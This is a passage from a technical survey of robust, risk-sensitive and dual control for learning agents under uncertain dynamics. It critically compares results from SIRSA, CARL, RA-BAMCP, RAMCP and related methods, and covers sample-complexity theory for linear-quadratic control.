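| Set-conditioned WCPG | 34.7 ± 0.7 | 174.5 ± 10.0 | 3871 ± 207 | 68.3 ± 4.6 |
| EPOpt | 36.3 ± 0.6 | 172.2 ± 7.3 | 2272 ± 218 | 43.2 ± 5.4 |
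| WCPG | 34.8 ± 0.6 | 165.5 ± 17.7 | 3747 ± 229 | 33.8 ± 7.2 |
| Policy ensemble | 36.8 ± 0.3 | 178.0 ± 7.1 | 3988 ± 75 | 45.2 ± 3.0 |
| True context given | 38.6 ± 0.3 | 172.2 ± 4.1 | 4246 ± 59 | 78.2 ± 3.6 |

SIRSA has the highest worst-case return in every task among the policies that aren't given the true context, but in three of the four tasks its lead over the next-best method is at most about one standard error. In peg insertion, the fourth task, it leads identification alone by 9.7 points, with a standard error of about 6.2. Its lead over set-conditioned EPOpt there is 12.8 points, a little over two standard errors.

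The largest and clearest differences in the peg column come from giving EPOpt and WCPG the initial set, not from SIRSA. This raised EPOpt's worst-case return from 43.2 to 70.6, and WCPG gained even more. Much of the benefit of multi-set robustness therefore comes from telling the policy what the engineer already knows before the robot moves.

SIRSA's peg score is also higher than that of the policy given the true context, 83.4 compared with 78.2. Knowing the context cannot make a perfectly trained policy worse, so the difference must come from chance or imperfect training, and it is smaller than its standard error. But the policy that knows the context has the higher average return, 122.0 compared with 109.5 for SIRSA.

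The peg scores are also inconsistent with the published description, in which an episode has 50 steps and the reward is at most 1 per step. The return therefore cannot exceed 50, yet most of the reported worst cases do, and one average is 122. Either the episodes or the rewards must have been different. A common scale factor would not change the ranking of the methods, but a score of 83.4 cannot be interpreted as a number of steps with the peg in place.

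### What the worst-case weighting contributed

Xie and colleagues ran SIRSA and the versions of EPOpt and WCPG at four values of α and put the best result for each in the main comparison. The full results for SIRSA show which values those were:

| α | Obstacle course | Minitaur | Half-Cheetah | Peg insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 37.9 ± 0.2 | 169.1 ± 9.0 | 3742 ± 209 | 81.1 ± 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 37.9 ± 0.2 | 167.1 ± 9.3 | 4126 ± 72 | 83.4 ± 4.5 |
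| 0.75 | 37.5 ± 0.2 | 149.6 ± 11.5 | 3583 ± 298 | 76.2 ± 4.4 |
| 1 (plain average) | 37.4 ± 0.3 | 187.8 ± 7.6 | 4146 ± 112 | 73.5 ± 4.7 |

SIRSA's scores of 187.8 for Minitaur and 4146 for Half-Cheetah come from α = 1, where the update keeps all 50 contexts and gives bad ones no extra weight, so risk aversion cannot explain its lead in those tasks. EPOpt, WCPG and their set-conditioned versions also had their best worst-case scores at α = 1 on both robots.

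At α = 1, SIRSA has almost the same objective as identification alone, so the two should score about the same. Their scores are within 0.2 points of each other on the obstacle course and the peg task. On Half-Cheetah, SIRSA scores 372 points higher. That difference has a standard error of about 340, so it may be due to chance, or it may come from averaging the critic over 50 contexts.

The weighting seems to help in peg insertion. The worst-case return is 73.5 at α = 1, about the same as the 73.7 from identification alone, and rises to 83.4 at α = ½. The obstacle course shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. These are the two tasks in which a parameter stays hidden until the agent makes contact. A running robot can infer its mass and friction from its own motion, which may leave little uncertainty to be cautious about.

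The evidence for that reading is suggestive at best. The gain from α = 1 to α = ½ in the peg task is about one and a half standard errors. It is also the best of four tries, scored on the same test sets that Xie and colleagues report, while identification alone had a single try. If four equally good settings each had an error of 4.5 points, the highest-scoring one would, on average, look 4.6 points better than it really was. The average return was also higher at α = ½, at 109.5 versus 103.1. A policy successfully trained to maximize average return should have the highest average return, so some of the improvement may come from easier training rather than caution.

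The evidence is firmer for SIRSA's way of applying risk sensitivity. At α = 0.25 in the peg task, its worst-case return is 81.1, compared with 22.1 for set-conditioned EPOpt and zero in every run for plain EPOpt. EPOpt learns only from its worst runs, which contain few successes, and the task gives no reward until the peg is in. SIRSA trains its critic on all runs and applies the risk weighting only when it updates the policy. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to EPOpt, because Xie and colleagues rebuilt it on soft actor-critic. The original version did well at α = 0.1 in the hopper tests.

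Other settings mattered less. In the peg task, drawing more than 50 contexts brought no significant benefit, and neither did raising the number of networks from 4 to 8 or 16.

### Changing dynamics and wrong starting guesses

Xie and colleagues ran three harder tests on Half-Cheetah. In one, the initial set covered the entire range of contexts, so it gave the policy almost no information. SIRSA's return was 4281 ± 73, compared with 3619 ± 95 for the policy ensemble and 3608 ± 468 for identification alone. SIRSA beat the ensemble by more than five standard errors, which is good evidence that learning during the run helps, because the ensemble never updates its set. The evidence that caution helps is weaker, because the score for identification alone varies so much between training runs that SIRSA's lead over it is only about 1.4 standard errors.

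In another test, the context changed every 50 steps to a new one drawn from the initial set. SIRSA returned 4913 ± 65, the ensemble 4698 ± 31, and identification alone 4277 ± 341. The policy given each new context as it arrived returned only 4580 ± 63. Xie and colleagues conclude that adapting the degree of caution to the current set is a reasonable way to handle changing dynamics. But if this test used α = 1, as the main Half-Cheetah result did, SIRSA was maximising an average, with no added weight on bad outcomes.

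The remaining test gave the policies a wrong initial set. The true context lay outside it in every parameter, by 0.25σ to σ, where σ is the set's width. Set-conditioned EPOpt, set-conditioned WCPG and the policy ensemble lost performance quickly as this distance grew. SIRSA and the identification-only policy degraded more slowly because their networks can use the data to move the set. Since both did well, their advantage comes from identification. The test covers a bad initial guess about known parameters, which is an easier problem than a parameter missing from the model.

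### True contexts and deliberate exploration

Training SIRSA requires knowing the true context of every training environment. A simulator provides this automatically, but a fleet of real robots would not. The engineer must also choose in advance which parameters belong in the context, though Xie and colleagues suggest that a network could learn its own representation instead. The method also needs an initial uncertainty set for each new environment. Xie and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

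SIRSA also does not seek information. As the equations are written, the critic receives the state, the action and the context but not the uncertainty set, so it cannot assign an action more value for narrowing that set. By design, this hardly matters in the main tasks, whose hidden parameters Xie and colleagues describe as either impossible to narrow down or visible within a single step. They leave open what would happen if the agent needed a coordinated series of actions to learn a parameter, and whether seeking such information would make it more robust.

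### CARL: caution over several attempts

CARL, the method that Xie and colleagues consider closest to theirs, allows the agent to fail a few times. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, compare it to driving a rental car slowly and with wide turns at first. The agent practises in varied simulated environments where accidents have no consequences. It then has 10 episodes, or 15 in one task, to adapt to a new environment where an accident ends the run.

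CARL trains several networks, usually five, to predict the next state from the current state and action across all the practice environments. It never estimates the context, and the networks don't receive it as an input, so their predictions spread out to cover the possibilities. A planner then searches for a good sequence of actions by simulating many possible outcomes of each one. After every step in the new environment, CARL retrains the networks on the old and new data, which narrows the spread.

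One version of CARL scores each plan by the average of its worst half of predicted returns, which amounts to CVaR with α = ½. The other requires the designer to label catastrophic states during practice, such as touching the edge of the road. It then subtracts a penalty for every predicted state that a network classifies as likely to be catastrophic. The penalty is so large that one such prediction, from one network at one step, outweighs any reward the task offers.

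The version with labelled catastrophes did much better. In a driving task, the training cars were between 0.05 and 0.1 wide, and the widest test car was 0.2. This version was the only method that turned the corner with the widest car, while the others hit the edge of the road in nearly every episode. It drove more slowly, swung wide, and sometimes backed up to complete the turn.

Scoring plans by their worst predicted returns was less reliable. On a Half-Cheetah with a disabled front foot, this version reached a return of about 750, compared with nearly 1200 for the same learning system without caution and about 1400 for the version with labels. When a robot hand had to rotate balls larger than those it had practiced with, the version based on returns dropped them more often than the other two. In a pole-balancing task with the longest pole, both versions of CARL lasted longer than the alternatives,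 but they too failed in nearly every episode.

SIRSA also guards against low returns rather than labelled dangers. The CARL results suggest that this can be a mistake when the context is far from anything in training, because predicted returns are then a poor indicator of danger. They do not test SIRSA, which uses a learned policy instead of a planner, and Xie and colleagues did not compare it with CARL.

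More caution did not always reduce accidents. Zhang and colleagues varied how high a network's predicted probability of catastrophe had to be before it counted. With a threshold of 25%, the car often did not turn at all and sometimes drove into other edges of the road that it had not encountered in training. With a threshold of 75%, the car did best at widths seen in training but hit the edge most often when it was wider. A threshold of 50% gave the best overall results.

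CARL and SIRSA also differ in which uncertainty they treat as reducible. If the arm in the peg task had ten attempts, it could try the near box once, find that the peg jams, and use the far box from then on. With only one attempt, its uncertainty about the peg's size is irreducible.

### Related and later methods

An earlier paper, *Adaptive Risk Sensitive Model Predictive Control with Stochastic Search* (2021), combines identification with risk-sensitive control without a learned policy. Its controller optimises CVaR by random search, using its current belief about the uncertain parameters. In tests on a pendulum and a pole on a cart, it outperformed a risk-sensitive reinforcement learning method. SIRSA does the equivalent work during training, so it has less to compute while the robot moves.

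*GRAM* (2024) uses a robust adaptation module to achieve a similar combination. The policy adapts when the context looks familiar and turns to robust behaviour when its estimate of the context is uncertain.

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the missing guarantees with certificates that an engineer can compute from test runs of any trained policy. She could in principle apply this method to SIRSA by treating the identifier and the policy as one system. The certificate would cover new environments of the kind she sampled, but would provide little information about other kinds.

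*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) considers two ways to train a policy on sampled environments before certifying it. One uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that performs well across the samples. The other learns intervals for the transition probabilities, widens them until they cover all the sampled environments, and solves for the worst case. The resulting policy has no memory, so it may fall short of the best robust policy, because some problems require memory or randomisation. SIRSA's changing uncertainty set gives its policy a form of memory.

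*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) is closer to set-membership identification. It converts confidence intervals for transition probabilities into limits on the underlying parameters, which gave tighter sets and stronger certified guarantees than ellipsoidal sets. These improvements require more computation. In the online experiments, the program had to rebuild and solve the model repeatedly as data arrived, so the test problems were smaller than in the experiments where it solved each model only once.

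There appears to be no independent retest of SIRSA. A useful one would fix α before the test scores are known, use more than 10 training runs per method, and include CARL's version with labelled catastrophes. It could also begin by establishing what reward the peg task gives.

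## Acting in order to learn: dual control and Bayes-adaptive planning

SIRSA learns only from the data its actions happen to produce. The fourth position is that a controller should choose its actions partly for the information they will provide. On this view, identification and caution don't need separate designs, because both follow from minimising the expected cost of the whole run, as long as the plan accounts for what the controller will learn later.

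The braking car illustrates the benefit of such a plan. Suppose the road ahead has the same friction as the road under the car, and the obstacle is still well over 102 m away. Braking at 3 m/s² reveals whether μ is 0.2. In the three cases out of four where it isn't, the car can begin its final stop 51 m from the obstacle instead of 102 m, which saves about 2.5 seconds. The test slows the car slightly and, in the fourth case, makes it skid.

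### Caution that stops learning

The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum introduced dual control in 1960. The name refers to the two jobs of every input, which are to steer the system and to investigate it. The two can conflict, as a system with one unknown parameter shows:

y⁺ = y + bu + e.

Here y is the deviation from a target, u is the input, and e is noise with variance 1. The controller's belief about b is a normal distribution with mean m and variance P. If only the next step matters, it should minimise

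E[(y⁺)²] = (y + mu)² + Pu² + 1.

The term Pu² is the price of not knowing b, since the input multiplies any error in b. Setting the derivative, 2m(y + mu) + 2Pu, to zero gives the cautious controller:

u = −my/(m² + P).

With P = 0 this becomes the certainty-equivalent input, −y/m. As P grows, the input shrinks towards zero.

After the step, the controller updates its belief and the variance of b falls to P/(1 + Pu²), so a small input provides little information about b. With m = 0.2, P = 1 and y = 1, the cautious controller applies −0.19 and leaves the variance at 0.96. The certainty-equivalent controller applies −5, which is reckless when even the sign of b is in doubt, but it cuts the variance to 0.04.

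Control engineers call the result the turn-off phenomenon. High uncertainty makes the input small, the small input leaves the uncertainty high, and the controller practically switches itself off. At m = 0 the input is zero, so neither m nor P ever changes. At m = 0.2 control does return, but only after y is far from the target. If the belief stayed about the same for 25 steps, noise would typically push y about 5 away from the target, and the input would then be close to 1, large enough to be informative. If b also drifts, P can grow in the meantime and make the controller even more cautious.

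The remedy is probing, which means applying a larger input than the next step alone would justify. The right amount follows from planning two steps ahead. The second step is the last one, so the cautious formula is optimal there, and numerical integration gives the expected total for each first input:

| First input | Expected squared deviation after one step | Variance of b afterwards | Expected total over two steps |
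|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.92 |
| Cautious, −0.19 | 1.96 | 0.96 | 4.86 |
| Best for two steps, about −0.6 | 2.13 | 0.74 | 4.69 |
| Certainty equivalence, −5 | 26.0 | 0.04 | 28.0 |

The best first input is three times the cautious one but still far from −5, so the calculation justifies only limited probing. This input makes the first step 9% worse and the second 12% better.

Practical controllers often imitate this by adding a reward for information to a one-step objective, and the designer must choose the size of that reward. In this example, the controller rewards information by penalizing the remaining variance. A weight of 1.2 on the variance gives an input of about −0.6, and a weight of 5 gives about −1.2. A fixed weight also keeps the controller probing on the last step, when no later step can use the information.

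### Planning over beliefs

For longer runs, the controller has to plan over its own future beliefs. Let Vₖ(y, m, P) be the lowest expected cost from step k onwards. Then

Vₖ(y, m, P) = min over u of E[(y⁺)² + Vₖ₊₁(y⁺, m⁺, P⁺)].

Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming, which solves such equations backwards from the last step, gives the optimal dual controller in principle, but in practice the table of values is too big. The example has three variables, so a grid with 100 values of each needs a million entries. A system with three state variables and four unknown parameters has 17 variables, because the belief about the parameters adds four means and ten variances and covariances. Even a grid with ten values of each would need 10¹⁷ entries.

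Bayes-adaptive planning is the same idea for Markov decision processes. The planner adds the history h, which determines the belief, to the ordinary state s. The probability of each next state is then its average over all the transition models T that remain possible:

T⁺(s′ | s, h, a) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) P(T | h) dT.

Nothing in this enlarged process is unknown, because the belief changes by a fixed rule, Bayes' theorem. An ordinary planner can therefore solve it, and the solution explores exactly as much as is needed to maximize expected performance under the prior.

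A betting game that Rigter and colleagues use as a test illustrates this. The agent starts with 10 units of money and may bet 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 in each of six rounds. It doesn't know its chance of winning a round, but has a beta prior with parameters 10/11 and 1/11, which puts the chance of winning the first bet at 91%. This prior is weak and concentrates near 0 and 1, so a single loss reduces the estimate to 45% and a single win raises it to 95%. The first bet therefore gives the agent information about its chance of winning later rounds, as well as winning or losing money.

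The number of possible histories multiplies with every step, so planners sample them instead of listing them all. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible futures, mostly the promising ones. Guez, Silver and Dayan adapted it to Bayes-adaptive problems in an algorithm called BAMCP. Each simulation draws one complete environment from the current belief and uses it throughout, which avoids recomputing the belief at each simulated step.

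### One budget for a bad environment and bad luck

BAMCP maximises the average return. Rigter and colleagues maximise the CVaR of the total return instead, which covers both a bad environment and bad luck. They prove that this amounts to planning against an adversary who can make bad environments more likely, by a factor δ, and bad transitions within each environment more likely, by factors ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on. Along every possible history, the adversary must satisfy

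δ × ξ₁ × ξ₂ × … ≤ 1/α.

The product explains why the CVaR of the braking car's stopping distance was 112 m at α = ⅛ in the earlier example. The adversary may multiply probabilities by up to 8. A factor of 4 makes the icy road certain, and the remaining factor of 2 makes the unfavourable noise certain. At α = ¼ the limit is 4, which is only enough to make the icy road certain, and the CVaR is 102 m.

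For planning, Rigter and colleagues turn this into a turn-based game with an extra state variable y, which starts at α and tracks the remaining budget. After each of the agent's actions, the adversary multiplies the probability of each next state by a factor of at most 1/y, and y is then multiplied by the factor for the state that occurs. In the betting game with α = 0.2, if the adversary triples the chance of losing the first bet from 9% to 27%, a loss leaves it a maximum factor of 1.67 for later rounds. A win leaves it a maximum of about 6.2, because it made a win less likely.

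Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (RA-BAMCP), searches this game with a tree whose layers alternate between the agent, the adversary and chance. Unlike the agent, which has only a few actions to compare, the adversary has a continuum of possible distortions, so the algorithm starts with a short list of them and lengthens it slowly, to about ten entries after 100,000 visits. It chooses each new distortion using a Gaussian process fitted to those already tried. When Rigter and colleagues added random distortions instead, performance was worse for the same amount of computation. The algorithm runs 100,000 simulations before the first action and another 25,000 before each later one.

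The other test was a navigation task. A car crosses a town with four types of road whose travel times it has to learn, and it receives 80 on arrival minus the time taken. Rigter and colleagues ran each method for 2,000 episodes per setting. They compared theirs with BAMCP, with a policy-gradient method that adjusts a parametrised policy to improve CVaR, and with two forms of value iteration, a standard dynamic-programming method. One form plans over beliefs. The other replaces the unknown environment by its average and plans as if that were the truth. The table gives the average return over the worst 3% and the worst 20% of episodes, with every method except BAMCP set to optimise the level in that column:

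| Method | Betting, worst 3% | Betting, worst 20% | Driving, worst 3% | Driving, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-BAMCP | 9.98 | 20.09 | 23.51 | 27.76 |
| Value iteration over beliefs | 10.00 | 20.77 | too slow to run | too slow to run |
| Value iteration on the average environment | 0.00 | 19.33 | 20.65 | 20.42 |
| Policy gradient | 2.90 | 19.85 | 23.92 | 24.70 |
| BAMCP (plain average) | 0.00 | 17.07 | 5.56 | 21.46 |

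Value iteration on the average environment gets zero because it discards uncertainty about the environment. It assumes a fixed 91% chance of winning, which makes the probability of six losses in a row about one in 1.8 million. Under the actual prior, the probability is 1.9%, because one hidden parameter governs all six rounds.

RA-BAMCP scores at or near the best in every column of the table, while policy gradient does badly in two. RA-BAMCP's clearest win is driving at the 20% level. In driving at the 3% level, policy gradient scores slightly higher. In betting at the 20% level, the four risk-averse methods lie within 1.5 points of each other, with standard errors of about 1.

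Whether RA-BAMCP needs much less computation also depends on how many episodes the agent plays. Value iteration over beliefs took 8,620 seconds to solve the betting game, but that solution can be reused in every later episode. RA-BAMCP at the 20% level took 79 seconds per episode, so value iteration takes less total time after about 110 episodes.

Protecting against bad episodes lowers the mean return. In driving, it falls from 50.2 with BAMCP to 38.3 at the 20% level and 29.6 at the 3% level. In betting, it falls from 59.4 to 46.8 and then to 10.0, because at the 3% level the agent almost never bets. The first bet loses with probability 9%, so the worst 3% of cases would all be ones where the agent lost that bet, and the safest choice is to keep the original 10. An agent that does so learns nothing about its chances during the game.

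This resembles the turn-off phenomenon but has a different cause. The cautious controller stops learning because it plans only one step ahead, and a longer horizon corrects the mistake. The agent that never bets already plans over the full horizon. Under the criterion it was given, gathering the information does more harm than good, so only a different α would change its decision.

Rigter and colleagues drew every test environment from the agent's own prior, so they didn't test what happens when the prior is wrong. Their method also has to compute the belief at each new chance node of the search tree, because the adversary's options depend on the transition probabilities there. It therefore can't use BAMCP's shortcut of sampling models only at the root of the tree, and without that shortcut it can't handle complicated priors.

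### When the prior is wrong

RAMCP (Robust Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning) protects against an error in the prior itself. Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty*, point out that any spread-out belief is wrong in one sense, since the true distribution puts all its weight on the model that is actually true. They assume a finite list of models and solve

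max_π min_b Σᵢ b(i) E[return | model i, π],

where the adversary picks b from the beliefs within a permitted distance of the prior. With CVaR, the usual cap of 1/α applies to each model's probability. As in SIRSA's criterion, chance within each model averages out, so the adversary can't tamper with luck.

Whether the objective should ignore luck depends on the application. Rigter calls an objective that ignores luck natural when a policy will run many times in the same environment, because good and bad luck then average out. They don't average out for the car facing a single obstacle.

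If an agent and an adversary each reply only to the other's latest choice, they can cycle. The agent prepares for model A, the adversary shifts weight to model B, the agent prepares for B, and the adversary shifts the weight back. RAMCP avoids this with fictitious play, in which each side replies to the average of the other's past choices. A small linear programme computes the adversary's reply, and tree search approximates the agent's. Sharma and colleagues prove that one version, RAMCP-F, converges to an optimal policy. A faster version, RAMCP-I, updates its estimates as it goes and has no such proof, but it gave similar results in a two-round bandit problem with four gambles of unknown odds.

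Their larger test simulates a patient with 20 levels of health, who starts at level 3. The agent chooses among three treatments and looks four steps ahead. The patient has one of 15 hidden response profiles, and the agent's prior gives one profile 25% and each of the others about 5.4%. Planning with α = 1 did best when the prior was correct but got worse quickly as the real mix of patients moved away from it. With α = 0.2 the results depended less on the mix, but the average return under the correct prior was lower. With α = 0.6 the policy gained some of this robustness and lost only a little average return under the correct prior. Sharma and colleagues also tried an exponential reweighting of the rewards, a common shortcut to risk aversion, and it lowered the expected return under every mix they tested.

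Sharma and colleagues argue that worst-case control over a set of models is poorly suited to learning. Evidence that makes a model less likely without ruling it out doesn't change the set, so it doesn't change the controller. A method that reweights a belief over models can use such evidence, but it needs a list of models that includes one close to the truth. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) makes the related criticism that RAMCP still assumes a specific parametric form for the unknown transitions.

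Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that risk aversion generally discourages exploration. They apply an exponential utility to the expected return under each possible model, and report that risk-averse agents explore only when the potential gain is much larger. Their grid-world experiment only partly supports this conclusion. Risk-seeking agents explored too much and had higher losses, but risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically. The betting game is a clearer example, since an agent that optimizes only for the worst 3% of outcomes has no reason to place a bet.

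### Caution that fades with data

A family of methods called Bayesian risk Markov decision processes takes a cheaper route. Instead of planning over every future belief, the agent applies a risk measure ρ to its present belief ψ about the unknown parameters θ:

V(s) = max over a of ρ_θ∼ψ [ r(s, a) + γ E_θ[V(s′)] ].

The agent acts for a while, updates ψ and solves the equation again. As the belief narrows, its worst cases move closer to the average, so the agent becomes less cautious even though α stays fixed.

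Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how fast this happens when ρ is CVaR. For a fixed policy and N observations, the equation undervalues each step by about

γσ φ(z_α)/(α√N),

where z_α is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability α, φ is the normal density, and σ grows with the spread of the values that may follow a state and with the scarcity of data there. (Wang and Zhou number their risk levels the other way round, with 1 as the most cautious.) For α = 0.1 the factor φ(z_α)/α is about 1.75, for α = ½ it is 0.80, and for α = 1 it is zero. A hundred times as much data reduces the pessimism to a tenth.

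These agents learn, but they don't account for the value of learning when they plan. The equation uses the current belief at every future step and treats θ as an independent draw each time, much as a rectangular uncertainty set lets nature choose independently in each state. The agent therefore needs a separate incentive to explore.

*Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) replaces CVaR with a quantile of the agent's belief about an action's value. Suppose one action has a known value of 0.6, and the agent believes that another has a value of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The uncertain action scores 0.24 at the 10% quantile, so the agent avoids it, but 0.76 at the 90% quantile, so the agent tries it. The quantile starts low, when data are scarce, and rises later, especially for actions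 the agent has seldom taken.

Song and colleagues contrast this with bonuses for rarely tried actions, which are largest at the beginning, when the agent's estimates are least reliable. They say that Wang and Zhou's 2025 algorithm relies on such a bonus for its analysis of regret, the total return lost by not knowing the best policy from the start. Song and colleagues' bound on regret, averaged over the prior, grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so if the agent runs 100 times as long, the bound on its average loss per step falls to about a tenth.

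A schedule like this suits an inventory manager or an online service, where a bad decision costs money and the next one can be better. It suits a car much less, because the actions the agent has seldom taken include the ones it avoided for good reason, and it will tend towards them if it later becomes optimistic. Song and colleagues themselves distinguish their problem from safe exploration, in which some actions are dangerous however much the agent knows.

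Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use an inner risk measure for chance and a separate outer one for unknown dynamics. In their example, a policymaker wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but isn't sure how incomes are distributed. The inner measure averages income over the poorest 5% of people, and the outer one averages the results over the worst half of the possible distributions.

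The results can differ a lot from those of a single budget. For the braking car with noise of ±10 m, setting both measures to ½ gives 86 m, which is the average distance for the two slippery surfaces plus 10 m. A single budget of ¼, the product of the two settings, gives 102 m because the adversary can use all of it on ice. Two settings give the designer more control over what she guards against, but she has to justify both.

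### Exploring within limits

None of the methods in this section so far guarantees that the agent will stay safe while it learns. Several recent methods restrict exploration, and their safety guarantees vary widely in strength.

In *Robust exploration in linear quadratic reinforcement learning*, Umenberger, Ferizbegovic and colleagues (2019) choose inputs for a linear system with a quadratic cost by minimising the worst-case cost over the models that the data still support. Their method excites the system most in the directions that affect this cost. It therefore does little to learn a parameter that hardly influences the controller, however uncertain that parameter is. They report better performance and robustness than other methods, both in simulation and on a servo rig with hardware in the loop. The method does not impose constraints on the state.

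*RACER*, by Stachowicz and Levine (2024), trains a small rally car to drive fast off-road. The policy maximises a risk-sensitive criterion that includes uncertainty about the critic's predictions, which discourages the car from entering unfamiliar states. Training also starts with tight limits on the car's actions and widens them gradually, so that early mistakes happen at low speed. In experiments, Stachowicz and Levine found far fewer safety violations during training and, in simulated tasks, better final policies, but they give no proof of either improvement.

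A stronger guarantee is available when the engineer can write down the system's equations and a firm limit on the disturbances. Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, let a drone make detours in order to learn, but only after checking them. Each planning cycle has four steps:

1. Compute a backup path to the goal that is safe for every parameter value still possible.
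2. Design detours of several lengths that excite the unknown parameters and then rejoin the backup path.
3. Reject any detour that could leave the safe region or would take the cost of the whole mission over a fixed budget.
4. Fly the remaining detour with the largest predicted reduction in uncertainty, discounted for its length, or the backup path if no detour remains.

Set-membership identification then narrows the range of parameter values, and the cycle repeats. To predict this narrowing before flying, the planner uses the fact that two parameter values can produce the same measurement only if their effects differ by at most twice the disturbance limit. This estimate is pessimistic. For the cart in the set-membership example, it predicts that a push of 1 will leave an interval of width 0.4, but the actual measurement left one of width 0.2.

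Naveed and colleagues prove that the mission stays safe and within budget. The proof assumes that the drone observes its state perfectly and stays inside the tube around each path, that the first backup path fits within the budget, and that narrowing the parameter range never makes the backup path use more of the budget.

They tested the method on two simulated drones with a budget of 110% of the original robust plan's cost. With one unknown drag coefficient, a six-second detour helped cut the uncertainty by 88%, and the mission's cost was 82.5% of the baseline. With two unknown coefficients, the uncertainty fell by 34% and 89%, and the cost was 81.3% of the baseline. The 34% reduction was smaller because the drone flew in a narrow corridor, where many detours were unsafe.

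The savings look good, but the baseline never updates its uncertainty. A drone that flew the ordinary robust path and learned from the data it collected along the way might have achieved much of the same reduction, and Naveed and colleagues don't report that comparison. The method also ranks detours by how much they narrow the parameter range, regardless of how much the narrower range would reduce the cost, so it may use some of its budget to learn a parameter that doesn't affect the mission. The 2019 linear–quadratic method handles this better, and Naveed and colleagues list the link between uncertainty and cost as future work.

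*Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version that covers cases in which no safe backup is available by construction, and applies it to a drone and to a racing car with unknown tyre friction. Here the budget explicitly limits the predicted cost of exploration. Bounding the realised cost, which depends on the true parameters, would require further assumptions.

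For the racing car, sampling replaces the worst-case safety check. The planner simulates a manoeuvre under many parameter values and disturbances drawn uniformly from the sets still possible, and allows it if the estimated chance of a violation is small enough. This does not guarantee a low failure rate on every road, because all manoeuvres on the same road share one friction coefficient, μ. Suppose μ could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and a manoeuvre fails whenever μ is below 0.22. Only 3.3% of the sampled values fail, so the manoeuvre passes a 5% limit even though it fails every time on a road where μ is 0.21.

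## How much data makes caution unnecessary

A controller gains less from caution as it gathers more data. For linear systems with unknown matrices and a quadratic cost, theorems relate the amount of data to the performance lost by ignoring uncertainty. These theorems cover certainty equivalence, robust control and domain randomization.

### Excess cost

The system is x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, where w is noise with unit variance, and the stage cost is xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The engineer knows Q and R but not A and B. She runs N experiments with random inputs, estimates A and B by least squares, and chooses a fixed gain K for the controller u = −Kx.

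Let θ* stand for all the unknown entries of A and B, and let C(K, θ*) be the long-run average cost per step. The excess cost is

C(K, θ*) − min over K′ of C(K′, θ*).

It is zero for the best gain and infinite for a gain that fails to stabilise the system.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, give a scalar example, x⁺ = ax + u + w, where the true a is 1.05 and the cost is x² + 1000u². The best gain is 0.106, with a cost of 112. If a is estimated as 1.01, certainty equivalence gives a gain of 0.042. The state then grows by 0.8% per step, so the cost is infinite.

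The certainty-equivalent gain stabilises this system whenever the estimate is above about 1.016. If the estimate is normally distributed around 1.05 with a standard error of 0.025, it falls below that value about 8% of the time. Four times as much data halves the standard error and cuts the chance of failure to 0.3%. An estimate that is off by one standard error then raises the cost by 3% or 7%, depending on the direction. Quadrupling the data again reduces that increase to about 1%.

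Like the theorems, the example distinguishes the burn-in from the rate. The burn-in is the amount of data needed before a bound on the excess cost applies. The rate is how fast that bound then falls as N grows.

### Robust control over an estimated error

*On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) relates the number of experiments to the performance of a robust controller. Its method, coarse-ID control, estimates A and B, bounds the error in each, and designs a controller that stabilizes every system within those bounds. According to *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the approach can readily be applied to other optimal control problems.

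For a system with n state variables and p inputs, Dean and colleagues prove that the error in B is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

16 (σ_w/σ_u) √((n + 2p) log(36/δ) / N),

where σ_w and σ_u are the standard deviations of the noise and the test inputs. With three states, three inputs, σ_w = σ_u and 95% confidence, the bound applies from 119 experiments, but it takes about 1.5 million to guarantee an error below 0.1. One reason it is so loose is that the proof uses only the last measurement of each experiment. Dean and colleagues suggest that engineers estimate the error by the bootstrap instead, which means refitting the model to simulated data and seeing how much the estimates vary.

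Computing the exact worst-case cost over the remaining model errors is intractable, so the method minimises an upper bound on it. The bound is the cost on the estimated system divided by 1 − h, where h is an upper limit on how strongly the model error can feed back through the loop. Keeping h below 1 guarantees stability by the small-gain theorem.

Let ε_A and ε_B be the error bounds for A and B, K* the best gain, and g the most that the ideal closed loop amplifies a disturbance at any frequency. Dean and colleagues prove that the relative excess cost is at most

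5ζ, where ζ = (ε_A + ε_B‖K*‖)g,

provided ζ is no more than 1/5. At that limit, the theorem guarantees only that the cost will be no more than double the minimum. Because estimation errors shrink as 1/√N, bringing the guaranteed excess down from 100% to 1% takes 10,000 times as much data.

### Why certainty equivalence has a faster rate

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) show in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that the excess cost of certainty equivalence falls as 1/N, where N is the number of samples, once the estimate is accurate enough. A small parameter error changes the gain roughly in proportion. Because the cost is a smooth function of the gain and is lowest at the optimal gain, a small change from that gain raises the cost roughly in proportion to the square of the change. Cutting the excess cost to a hundredth therefore takes 100 times as much data, instead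 of the 10,000 times it would take if the excess cost were proportional to the parameter error.

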